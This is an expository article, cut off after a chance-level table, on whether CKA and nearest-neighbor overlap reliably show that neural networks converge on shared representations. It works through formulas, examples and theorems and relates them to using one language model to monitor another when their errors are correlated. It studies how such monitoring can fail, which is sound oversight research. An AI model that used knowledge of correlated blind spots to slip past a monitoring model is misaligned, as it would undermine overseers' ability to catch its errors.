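# How reliable are CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap as evidence that neural networks converge on the same representations?

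## What the two scores measure and what they are used to show

Representational similarity scores measure how similarly two neural networks encode the same inputs. Researchers use them to test whether networks with different designs, training data or random starting points learn to represent inputs in the same way. To compute a score, they run the same inputs through both networks, record the internal activity, and use a formula to turn the two records into a single number. They use activity because comparing the networks' weights directly seldom answers the question. Two networks may differ in size, and even two copies of one design number their internal units arbitrarily. Most of the recent argument about convergence relies on two scores, centered kernel alignment (CKA) and mutual nearest-neighbor alignment, or neighbor overlap for short.

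The argument matters for supervising AI systems because developers now routinely use one language model to grade, filter or monitor the output of another. This check helps only when the checking model is right and the checked model is wrong, so it is less useful when the two models share mistakes. If separately trained models are converging on the same representations, their mistakes may be converging too, and a high similarity score can look like evidence of shared mistakes.

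### Representations, Gram matrices and centering

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit, which is the input's representation at that layer. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack the representations of many inputs into a table. The table has n rows, one for each input in the evaluation set, and d columns, one for each unit in the layer. The number d is the width of the representation.

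One model's table can't be subtracted from another's because the widths may differ, and column 12 in one model has no particular connection to column 12 in the other. The solution is to first compare inputs with each other within each model. For every pair of inputs, one multiplies the matching coordinates of their representations and adds up the results to get the inner product. It is large when the representations point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. The n-by-n table of these values is the Gram matrix. Two models of widths 768 and 4,096 have Gram matrices of the same size, and the entry for inputs 3 and 7 has the same meaning in both.

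Before the comparison, centering subtracts from each column its average over the evaluation set, which moves the mean of the points to the origin. Without centering, a large constant offset shared by all of a model's representations adds the same large constant to every entry of its Gram matrix, and two models with such offsets look alike however differently they arrange the inputs. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) gives a related example with tables of distances. For three points in a plane, the cosine similarity between two uncentered distance tables cannot fall below about one third, even when the arrangements are as different as three points allow. With centering, those same arrangements score zero.

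### The two formulas

Let X and Y be the centered tables of models A and B. Their Gram matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two matrices, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their Frobenius norms.

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand form comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CKA to the study of neural networks. In this form, the entries of YᵀX measure how strongly each unit of one model covaries with each unit of the other. CKA is 0 when no unit in A covaries with any unit in B, and 1 when the two centered Gram matrices are the same up to a constant factor.

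This is the linear version of CKA, which statisticians have known since the 1970s as the RV coefficient. Other versions replace the inner product with a different function of two representations, but Kornblith and colleagues found similar results either way in most of their experiments. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes the linear choice as nearly universal. Below, "CKA" means linear CKA unless stated otherwise.

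CKA is closely related to representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method used in neuroscience that correlates two models' tables of pairwise distances. Williams proved that linear CKA equals a version of RSA that uses squared distances and centers the tables before taking their cosine similarity. So although its formula contains no distances, CKA in effect compares every pairwise distance in one model with the corresponding distance in the other, and the magnitudes of those distances affect the score.

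Neighbor overlap discards the magnitudes. For each input i, find the k inputs whose representations lie nearest to it in model A and call that set N_A(i). Do the same in model B. The score is the average share of neighbors that the two sets have in common:

overlap = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Neighbor overlap is 1 when every input has the same k neighbors in both models and 0 when no input has even one neighbor in common. The order of the neighbors doesn't matter. Unrelated models still score above zero on average. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that if the n inputs of one model are paired at random with those of the other, the expected score, or chance level, is k/(n−1), because each neighbor in one set has that probability of appearing in the other.

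### What leaves each score unchanged

Choosing a similarity score means choosing which differences between models to ignore. Rotating or reflecting all the points in a representation together changes neither CKA nor nearest-neighbor overlap, because it preserves every inner product and distance, and therefore the Gram matrix and the neighbor sets. Reordering the units is a special case, so their arbitrary order doesn't affect either score. Uniform scaling also leaves both scores unchanged. Doubling all coordinates quadruples every entry of the Gram matrix, but the denominator of CKA cancels that factor. Doubling the coordinates also doubles every distance, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbors.

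Neighbor overlap is unaffected by a much wider range of changes. The score stays the same as long as each input's ranking of the other inputs, from nearest to farthest, is preserved. For example, moving two clusters of inputs ten times farther apart generally changes CKA, but it doesn't change neighbor overlap if the rankings stay the same.

Shifting all the points by the same amount does not change CKA, because centering removes the shift. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the effect on neighbor overlap depends on how nearness is measured. A shift does not change straight-line distances, but it does change cosine similarity, the more common choice, which depends on angles measured from the origin. Two studies that both report "neighbor overlap" may therefore differ in whether a shift affects their scores.

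Stretching a representation unevenly, so that some directions grow and others shrink, can change both scores. Kornblith and colleagues criticized earlier measures mainly for ignoring such stretching.

### A worked example with six inputs

An example with six inputs is enough to show that CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap can diverge. Suppose each model has a width of one, so that every representation is a position on a line.

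| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest input in A | Nearest input in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | q | r |
| q | 1 | 3 | p | r |
| r | 3 | 1 | q | p |
| s | 10 | 10 | t | u |
| t | 11 | 13 | s | u |
| u | 13 | 11 | t | s |

Both models put p, q and r in one cluster and s, t and u in another. Within each cluster, two inputs swap positions between the models.

The first step in computing CKA is to subtract the average position, which is 6.33 in both models. This puts input p at −6.33 in both models, and q at −5.33 in A and −3.33 in B. The Gram entry for p and q is the product of their centered positions, about 33.8 in A and 21.1 in B. Because each model has only one coordinate, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. The sum of squared centered positions is 159.33 in each model, and the sum of the products across models is 151.33. The correlation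 is therefore 151.33/159.33, or about 0.95, and CKA is about 0.90.

The last two columns of the table differ in every row, so neighbor overlap at k=1 is 0, below the chance level of 1/5. At k=2, the two nearest neighbors of every input in both models are the other two members of its cluster, so the score is 1. The same two models have a CKA of 0.90 but a neighbor overlap of 0 or 1, depending on whether k is 1 or 2.

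The high CKA comes almost entirely from the gap between the clusters, which accounts for 94% of the variance in each model. Within the clusters, positions in the two models correlate at only 0.14. If the evaluation set contained only p, q and r, CKA would be 0.02. If the second cluster began at 100 instead of 10 in both models, CKA would rise above 0.99, but neighbor overlap would not change at any k.

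Whether these two models are "the same" depends on how someone uses them. A rule that separates the left cluster from the right works identically on both. But a rule that accepts every input below position 2 accepts p and q in model A, and p and r in model B. If r is the input it should reject, the rule is correct in A but wrong in B, even though the models have a CKA of 0.90.

### Matching layers across random seeds

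Before 2019, researchers usually compared networks with tools based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums of units in another. Scores built directly on CCA are unaffected by any invertible linear change to a representation, including uneven stretching. Raghu and colleagues defended this property by arguing that the next layer of a network could always undo such a change.

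Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to scores that stay the same under any invertible linear transformation. First, they proved that such a score is useless when the width is at least the number of inputs, because every representation whose rank equals the number of inputs then receives the same value. Some networks do have layers with more neurons than there are training examples. Second, they argued that a score should take scale into account, because gradient descent depends on the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random seeds develop similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale cannot distinguish two networks that match in those directions from two that match only in low-variance ones. CKA instead weights each pair of directions by the variance they carry in the two models.

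As their main experiment, a sanity check, they trained ten convolutional networks on the small-image collection CIFAR-10, identical except for their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they found the highest-scoring layer of another and counted a success if it was in the same position. The networks had ten layers, so guessing would succeed roughly 10% of the time. Linear CKA had a success rate of 99.3%, compared with 45.4% for linear regression from one layer to the other and 1.4% to 15.1% for five scores from the CCA family. The numerator of CKA alone, without the division that makes it insensitive to scale, had a success rate of 22.2%.

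This was an advance, since earlier work had suggested that networks from different seeds have little in common in their middle layers. The advantage was less clear on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, where every score that Kornblith and colleagues tried matched layers with some success and a CCA score did slightly better than linear CKA. The test also shows only that CKA tends to be higher for corresponding layers than for other layers of the same design. A score can rank layers perfectly even if its absolute value, such as 0.6 or 0.9, has no settled meaning.

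Two further findings in the same work encouraged the idea of convergence. CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as Kornblith and colleagues made the networks wider. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on the related dataset CIFAR-100 also had similar early layers, which resembled each other much more than they resembled the layers of untrained networks. CKA spread quickly after that, and Williams counted more than 1,600 citations by 2025.

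### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Five years later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and even kinds of data are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality". They argued that larger models trained on more tasks have fewer ways to succeed, so successful models should come to resemble each other. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as shadows of the same world.

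Part of their evidence came from comparing 78 vision models with each other. They computed neighbor overlap with k=10 on 1,000 photographs of places and sorted the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbors in common.

The cross-modal result, which compared models trained on different kinds of data, drew the most attention. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, ran the images through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and treated each image and its caption as one input. They scaled every representation to length one, clipped extreme values, and computed neighbor overlap with k=10. Since nobody knew in advance which layers of the two models might agree, they computed the score for every pair of layers and reported the highest. Overlap rose roughly linearly with how well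 the language model predicted text. It was highest for CLIP models, which are trained on images paired with text, and in a separate test it rose when the captions were more detailed.

The scores stayed low. The best pairs reached 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors. That is far above the roughly 0.01 that the chance-level formula gives for a single pair of layers under random pairing. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap of 0.84 between the best score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

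Huh and colleagues report in an appendix that their first attempts with CKA revealed only "a very weak trend of alignment", even between models of the same modality. They preferred neighbor overlap because CKA uses all pairs of inputs, including unrelated ones such as an orange and Bill Gates, whose exact distance may not matter. To connect the two scores, they built an intermediate one that keeps the products in CKA's formula but sums them only over inputs that are near each other in both models. This score equals CKA when the neighborhood includes all 1,024 inputs, and the upward trend became clearer as they shrank the neighborhood.

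Huh and colleagues had a sensible reason for their choice, though they made it after CKA had shown little. The cross-modal trend is best described as a trend in local neighborhoods. Still, most of the scores they tried ranked pairs of the 78 vision models in much the same order. Later work has disputed how much the original finding shows, notably Gröger and colleagues over the role of chance and Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, over the small evaluation set.

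### From a similarity score to shared mistakes

Neither Kornblith and colleagues nor Huh and colleagues set out to study supervision. The connection came afterwards. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, cite the convergence that Huh and colleagues reported and then raise the obvious next question, whether it also leads to more similar mistakes. Anyone who takes a high similarity score as a warning about supervision relies on an inference with three steps:

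1. A high score means that two models share a representation.
2. Models that share a representation make the same mistakes.
3. A model that makes the same mistakes as another is a poor check on it.

The claim about poor checks is the most secure because it almost follows from the definition of a check. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "false agreement" for when two models accept the same false claim. Neither model then objects, and from outside, their agreement looks the same as if both were right.

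Two models will share some mistakes by chance, so the claim needs a baseline. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) provide one in *Beyond accuracy*, which compares image classifiers with people. If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%. They will match on 82% of items by chance alone, so an agreement rate of 82% is no sign of a common flaw. An independent supervisor is therefore a model whose mistakes overlap with those of the supervised model no more than expected by chance, given their error rates.

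Whether a supervisor's errors are independent of the supervised model's can make a large difference. Gorbett and colleagues consider a supervised model that accepts 10% of false claims and a supervisor that accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the supervised model would accept 100 and the supervisor 50. If their errors are independent, both accept 5 claims on average, and the supervisor objects to the other 95 that the supervised model accepted. If all of the supervisor's errors are also errors of the supervised model, both accept 50, and the supervisor catches only half of the 100. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases. A supervisor that answers by coin toss is also independent but useless, so independence is not sufficient for good supervision.

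Models that share a representation plausibly share mistakes, because a network's later layers compute its answer from the representation and have trouble telling apart inputs that lie close together in it. If two models both place a photograph of a wolf among photographs of huskies, both are likely to answer "husky". But their later layers can use the same arrangement differently. Klabunde and colleagues warn that seemingly similar representations can still yield different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations, so one cannot in general expect measures of representational similarity to correlate with measures of output similarity. If two models behave very differently, and the final classification layer does not explain the whole difference, their representations must differ at some layer. A particular score at a particular layer could still miss that difference.

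Whether a high score shows that two models share a representation depends on what "shared" means. In the six-input example, two models have a CKA of 0.90 even though every input's nearest neighbor differs between them. They may count as sharing a representation if we care about broad categories, but not if we need to know whether they confuse the same pairs of inputs.

Even if all three steps hold, they don't justify choosing a supervisor because its similarity score with the supervised model is low. They imply that similar representations are bad for supervision, but different representations could be just as bad. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same output. Two models could likewise reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026)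 argues that when groups of language models pool their answers, choosing members for low CKA does little to make their errors differ.

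## Mathematical analysis: what can raise or lower each score

CKA and neighbor overlap each reduce an n-by-n table of comparisons to one number, and some parts of the table count far more than others. CKA depends mostly on the directions with the most variance and the inputs with the longest representations. Neighbor overlap depends mostly on inputs near the edge of a neighbor set and inputs that belong to many neighbor sets. Simple algebra shows how much each of these can change a score.

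### CKA as a weighted sum over directions

Model A's centered representations vary most along one direction, next most along a direction at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction gives a list of n positions, one per input. The sum of the squared positions is the direction's eigenvalue λ, which is proportional to the variance along that direction. Dividing the list by √λ gives an eigenvector u of the Gram matrix, whose squared entries add up to 1. The Gram matrix is the sum of λuuᵀ over all directions.

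Write μ and v for the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of model B. Putting both sums into the definition of CKA gives a form that Kornblith and colleagues used to compare it with CCA:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term uᵢ·vⱼ is the correlation between the inputs' positions along direction i in A and along direction j in B. One of the CCA scores is the equally weighted average of the squares of these correlations. CKA weights each square by the product of the eigenvalues of its two directions. If one direction has ten times as much variance as another in both models, a match in it counts a hundred times as much.

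Kornblith and colleagues also examined which directions are shared by two networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They multiplied each eigenvector of one network's Gram matrix by the other network's Gram matrix. For the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the second matrix stretched them by about as much as the first did and rotated them little. The number of such directions was well below the width of the layer. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, there were about ten, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

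The two networks may share little at that layer beyond the layout of the ten classes, which any two accurate classifiers might share. Whether the two networks also misclassify the same cat images as dogs could depend on directions that barely affect CKA.

### One shared direction

Suppose both models place every input identically along one direction, which has eigenvalue 10 in each. Each model also has twenty directions with eigenvalue 1, none of which correlates with any direction in the other model. The eigenvalues in each model add up to 30, so the shared direction carries a third of the variance.

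Only one term in the numerator of CKA is nonzero, and it equals 10 × 10 × 1 = 100. The sum of squared eigenvalues in each model is 100 + 20 = 120, so the denominator is √120 × √120 = 120. CKA is therefore 100/120, or about 0.83, although two thirds of the variance in each model has no counterpart in the other.

The result depends heavily on how the unshared variance is spread out. In the table below, the shared direction always has eigenvalue 10 and the unshared eigenvalues sum to 20.

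| Unshared directions in each model | Share of variance in the shared direction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with eigenvalue 20 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 5 with eigenvalue 4 | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| 20 with eigenvalue 1 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 200 with eigenvalue 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.98 |

Variance spread over many small directions adds almost nothing to CKA, because CKA squares the eigenvalues and so gives small ones even less weight. Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after the best rotation, adds up the strengths of the shared patterns instead of their squares (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026, *Contravariance Theory*). If we scale both models to the same total variance and convert the squared Procrustes distance to a similarity between 0 and 1, that similarity is one third in every row of the table.

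Neighbor overlap would also be low for the pair with a CKA of 0.83. Many inputs have nearly the same position along the shared direction, so the twenty unshared directions determine which of them are nearest. By a rough calculation, neighbor overlap at k=10 would be a few percent for 1,000 inputs with normally distributed positions, compared with 1% by chance.

Kornblith and colleagues had reasons for taking scale into account, so none of this makes CKA's weighting a mistake. But a supervisor has to catch particular errors. If the shared direction separates indoor from outdoor photographs and the errors are confusions between wolves and huskies, a CKA of 0.83 reflects agreement on a distinction that doesn't help the supervisor catch them.

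### One long vector

A single input can have the same effect as a dominant direction. Suppose one of 100 inputs, perhaps a blank image or a garbled caption, has a representation of length 10 in both models, while the other 99 have length 1. If the outlier points in a direction of its own, it contributes an eigenvalue of 10² = 100. The squared lengths of the other inputs add up to about 100. Suppose these inputs fill ten directions of eigenvalue 10, none of which correlates with any direction in the other model.

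If we ignore centering, which changes little here, the numerator of CKA is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the denominator is 100² + 10 × 10² = 11,000, so CKA is about 0.91. Without the outlier, CKA would be 0. One cell of the 100-by-100 Gram matrix, the outlier's inner product with itself, accounts for 10/11 of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

An outlier's influence grows with the fourth power of its length, because the inner product squares the length and comparing the matrices squares it again. In this example, CKA would be about 0.07 with an outlier three times as long as the other inputs, 0.38 with one five times as long, and 0.99 with one twenty times as long.

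Scaling every representation to length one before computing CKA can remove the problem. In this example, it lowers the score from 0.91 to about 0.001. Nonlinear versions of CKA can also help. The usual one uses a Gaussian function of distance, and Williams showed that this amounts to comparing distances after a transformation that levels off, so very large distances all count about the same. Linear and Gaussian CKA mostly agreed in Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, so outliers probably did not produce those results, but they could still affect scores for other models and evaluation sets.

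Neighbor overlap barely responds to an outlier of this kind. The score is an average over the 100 inputs, and the outlier contributes only one term. Because it lies far from every other input, it appears in none of their neighbor sets, so removing it doesn't change those sets. The score can therefore change by at most 1/100. If neighbors are chosen by cosine similarity, the outlier's length has no effect.

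### What neighbor overlap discards

Neighbor overlap gains this robustness by discarding all distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that neighbor sets carry strictly less information than the full set of distances, as part of a wider ordering of similarity criteria by strength.

The score can still fall because of a trivial change in distances. Suppose an input's tenth and eleventh neighbors in model A lie at distances 1.000 and 1.001. If model B only swaps their order, the input's overlap falls from 1 to 0.9. If B instead moves the nearest neighbor from distance 0.1 to 0.99, the overlap doesn't change, because the ten nearest neighbors are still the same.

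Shi and colleagues describe this with a theorem that bounds how many of an input's k nearest neighbors in model A are replaced in model B. For any cutoff distance in B, that number lies between the number of A's neighbors that are beyond the cutoff and the number of A's non-neighbors that are within it. With k = 10, if three neighbors are beyond the cutoff and three non-neighbors are within it, exactly three neighbors are replaced and the overlap for that input is 0.7.

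This part of the theorem holds for any two representations. A second part gives the expected number of replacements, to within a stated error, but it assumes that, given A's distances from the chosen input, B's distances from that input are independent of one another and vary continuously. The independence condition holds when inputs are sampled independently and the models are fixed. The theorem shows where overlap is lost, but researchers must still measure how many inputs cross the boundary for a given pair of trained models. It also doesn't show whether a crossing matters, since replacing a photograph of a beach with a near-identical one lowers overlap as much as replacing it with a photograph of a parking lot.

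Hubs, inputs that are near neighbors of many others, can distort neighbor overlap much more than outliers do. Suppose that two of 1,000 inputs are hubs that appear in the ten nearest neighbors of all the others in both models, and that the remaining eight neighbors match only at the chance rate. Neighbor overlap is then about 0.21, roughly twenty times the chance level, even though the models agree on almost nothing except which two inputs are hubs. Comparing the score with the average under random pairing does not reveal this, because shuffling the inputs separates one model's hubs from the other's and leaves that average at k/(n−1).

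An input can become a hub, a near neighbor of many other inputs, because of the length or direction of its representation. The squared distance between two representations is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. In spaces with many dimensions, most inner products tend to be small, so an input with a short representation lies relatively close to all the others. Cosine similarity ignores length, but an input whose representation points along the average direction of the evaluation set is also relatively close to the others.

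Hubs can also lower the score when the two models have different ones, because those hubs take up places in the neighbor sets that might otherwise have matched. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling to length one consistently raised the alignment between models. They attribute the gain to removing a bias specific to each model. This could work by reducing mismatched hubs, though their explanation does not depend on it.

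Hubs and outliers affect CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap in opposite ways. An input close to the average of the evaluation set has a centered representation close to zero, so the entries in its row of the Gram matrix are also close to zero and it hardly affects CKA. But it can be a hub that appears in hundreds of neighbor sets. A distant outlier can dominate CKA without appearing in any neighbor set.

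### Why neighborhoods might agree when distances do not

Huh and colleagues found a trend in neighbor overlap and almost none in CKA. Bangachev and colleagues propose a mathematical model of representations that would produce this pattern. Each input has a few attributes, such as "animal" or "striped", and an input's attributes are the same for every network. Each network assigns a direction to each attribute and represents an input as a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes, plus noise. The directions, weights and noise differ from network to network.

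In such a model, the inner product of two inputs is large when they share many attributes and small when they share few. Bangachev and colleagues prove this assuming that each input has few of the possible attributes, the attribute directions are nearly at right angles, the weights stay between fixed limits, and the noise is small. They conclude that strong models should nearly agree on local neighborhoods, but differences in weights and directions can change the global geometry.

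The proof supports this conclusion only loosely if "neighborhood" means the exact ten nearest inputs. Suppose the largest attribute weight is twice the smallest. Because the inner product squares the weights, one shared attribute with the largest weight then contributes as much as four with the smallest. One model could therefore rank an input that shares one attribute nearer than an input that shares a few others, and another model could rank them the other way, even if both satisfy every assumption. The theorem guarantees that models rank inputs that share many attributes nearer than inputs that share almost none, but it doesn't determine the order of inputs in between. That middle range may well be where two models' mistakes agree or differ.

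### The case for CKA: agreement between linear readouts

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) interpret the weights in CKA, which have so far looked like a source of distortion. They ask what a linear rule (a weighted sum of the units) could decode from each representation, and how closely the results from the two models would agree.

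Let z be a target with one number for each input, such as 1 for "contains a dog" and −1 for "does not". A readout from model A gives the values Xw, where w is the list of weights. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximizes the match between Xw and z minus a penalty of b/2 times the sum of squared weights. The best w is proportional to Xᵀz, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz, the Gram matrix times the target. The same steps for model B give YYᵀz.

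The agreement between the two readouts is their inner product, which is proportional to zᵀ(XXᵀ)(YYᵀ)z. Averaging this over many targets z whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated across inputs gives the sum of the products of matching entries in the two Gram matrices, which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of the corresponding averages for each model with itself gives CKA.

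A high CKA therefore means that linear readouts from the two models tend to agree, averaged over a wide range of possible tasks. This is the strongest mathematical reason to connect CKA with behavior. It also explains why eigenvalues matter. When large weights are penalized, a readout relies on directions that already vary a lot, so a direction with eigenvalue 10 counts ten times as much as one with eigenvalue 1. If the penalty is on the size of the readout instead of the weights, the same argument gives a CCA score, in which all directions count equally.

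The result assumes centered representations, linear readouts, and an unusual penalty. With this penalty, the readouts match those that ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, would give as its own penalty becomes very large. They are therefore not the readouts that fit the target best. Harvey and colleagues leave the extension to linear classifiers, which output categories instead of numbers, to future work.

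The assumption about targets matters most for supervision. Uncorrelated targets include tasks, rare in practice, in which two nearly identical photographs are as likely to have opposite labels as the same one. Harvey and colleagues show how to relax the assumption by weighting the average toward a chosen family of targets, but the result is no longer ordinary CKA.

A more basic problem is that CKA averages over many tasks, while a supervisor has only one. In the example with a CKA of 0.83, the readouts agree perfectly for a target that follows the shared direction and not at all for any target uncorrelated with it. The average is high only because the shared direction is so strong. Harvey and colleagues provide formulas for the best and worst targets as well as the average, and they suggest comparing models on a fixed target when the researcher has a specific hypothesis. For a supervisor,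 the obvious target would be whether a claim is true.

They also prove that Procrustes distance is stricter. If it is small after suitable scaling, the average difference between the readouts must be small too. The reverse is guaranteed only when the difference between the two Gram matrices is concentrated in a few directions. This fits the last row of the table above, where unshared variance in 200 directions hardly lowered CKA.

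Perfect agreement between possible readouts does not show how a model's later layers use a representation. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks can have identical representations, and hence a CKA of 1, but a Fisher alignment of 0. Fisher alignment compares the gradients that the tasks send to the output layer. A task compared with itself scores 1 on both measures, so Fisher alignment cannot be calculated from CKA alone. The proof constructs tasks with a CKA of 1 and a Fisher alignment of 0, but it does not estimate how common they are in practice.

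### One function, many representations

Harvey and colleagues start from a representation and ask what could be decoded from it. The result is much less favorable for every similarity score if one instead starts from what a network does and asks which representations are compatible with it.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study two-layer networks with no nonlinearity. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ to produce the hidden representation, and the second multiplies that by W₂ to produce the output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. But the hidden representation changes from W₁x to QW₁x, and its Gram matrix generally changes too, unless Q only rotates and rescales.

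Two such networks make the same mistakes, yet their CKA can be low. Conversely, if two networks share W₁ but have different W₂, their hidden layers have a CKA of 1, even though their outputs may have nothing in common.

Braun and colleagues derive all the weight settings that minimize the training error, assuming a squared-error loss and a hidden layer at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. They assume nothing about the structure of the data or the training method. Across these solutions, the hidden representations can take almost any form. In one demonstration, the hidden representations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves its task perfectly.

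If the weights must also be as small as possible, measured by their sum of squares, the training data completely determine the hidden Gram matrix, so any two such networks have a CKA of 1. If hidden activity and output weights must be as small as possible instead, the Gram matrix is again unique, but it is generally different from the first. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a CKA below 1 when each meets a different one of these requirements.

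Braun and colleagues find that robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network toward one of these constrained solutions, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. When small random errors disturb the weights of both layers, the expected loss grows with the size of the hidden activity and of the output weights, so the most robust networks have a unique Gram matrix. A high similarity score between two networks may therefore reflect a shared pressure toward small or robust solutions as well as a shared function.

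This affects how much the negative result should count, because common training methods do favor small weights, through explicit penalties or through the behavior of gradient descent itself. Kornblith and colleagues' wide networks with different seeds also had a CKA close to 1, so training evidently doesn't reach all solutions equally often. The theorem doesn't cover how training picks a solution, and nobody can yet give an exact description of all solutions for nonlinear networks.

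Braun and colleagues showed that this freedom is not limited to linear networks. They trained a two-layer nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. They had to optimize for this result deliberately, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary training produces.

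### A perfect linear map with a CKA near zero

Yamins and Nayebi reach a similar conclusion about CKA from a theory that otherwise supports convergence. Their main theorems concern "minimal" networks, roughly those with no redundant units, that solve a sufficiently hard task. Under further technical conditions, if the final layers of two such networks match up to a linear map, their earlier layers must match too, down to individual units. They call the underlying idea contravariance, because the set of possible solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

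This guarantee does not hold for raw CKA. Yamins and Nayebi prove this with two networks that compute the same function from the same two features, which are uncorrelated across the evaluation set and have equal variance. Network A contains M copies of the first feature and one of the second, while network B contains one of the first and M of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weight of the repeated feature among its copies, so the next layer receives the same signal in both.

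An invertible linear map turns one hidden representation into the other, so each predicts the other perfectly. But the copies change the eigenvalues. They are M and 1 in network A, and 1 and M in network B. The eigenvalue formula gives

CKA = (M·1 + 1·M) / (M² + 1) = 2M / (M² + 1)

The score is 1 when M=1, about 0.20 when M=10, and 0.02 when M=100, and it tends to 0 as M grows. Neighbor overlap also fails here. For large M, an input's neighbors in A are the inputs with a similar value of the first feature, and its neighbors in B are those with a similar value of the second. If the two features are independent, neighbor overlap falls to about the chance level, even though both networks encode the same two features.

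The construction works only if the two networks duplicate different features, and the copies must be exact. If both duplicated the same feature equally, CKA would stay at 1. The theorem shows that functionally identical networks can have a low score, but not how often training produces such pairs. Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct feature once before computing CKA, which restores a score of 1 when their conditions for a unit-by-unit match hold. They leave to future work whether trained models are close enough to minimal. For Transformers, the theory also does not predict a unit-by-unit match in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from layer to layer.

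In the other direction, Yamins and Nayebi prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, some rotation and rescaling brings one model's representations close to the other's, and a linear regression must also predict one from the other well. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of a match than a low score is of a mismatch, and they conclude that low raw CKA "by itself proves little".

How high CKA must be to guarantee a small squared error depends on the number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ, which can be as large as the sum of the two widths. The bound on the squared error grows with the square root of that number times 1 − CKA. In the last row of the table above, the models differ in 400 directions and CKA is 0.98, yet the best linear prediction of one model from the other explains only a third of the variance. For wide models, the bound may guarantee a small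 error only at scores much closer to 1 than those researchers usually call high. Researchers who report CKA could make it easier to interpret by listing the largest eigenvalues of both Gram matrices, so that readers can check whether a single direction could have produced the score.

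## Simulations with unrelated representations: how high a score chance alone produces

The eigenvalues of two models' Gram matrices also determine the CKA the models get when their representations are unrelated. This chance level can be close to 1, so a raw CKA of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that two models are related. The chance level for neighbor overlap is usually far lower and doesn't depend on the models.

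### CKA between two tables of random numbers

Suppose two models have width d, and every coordinate of every representation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of independent numbers. The sum is zero on average, but CKA squares it, and the average square is about n. YᵀX has d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about d²n.

The denominator compares each model with itself. XᵀX has d diagonal entries, each a sum of n squares. Each is therefore about n, and its square is about n². The other entries, roughly d² of them, have an average square of n. Together they add up to dn² + d²n, or dn(n + d). YᵀY gives the same sum, and multiplying the square roots of the two sums gives dn(n + d) again. Therefore

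chance level of CKA ≈ d²n / (dn(n + d)) = d / (d + n)

The table compares this with the chance level of neighbor overlap, k/(n−1).

| Width of both models | Inputs | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of neighbor overlap, k=10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,024 | 0.43 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.0010 |

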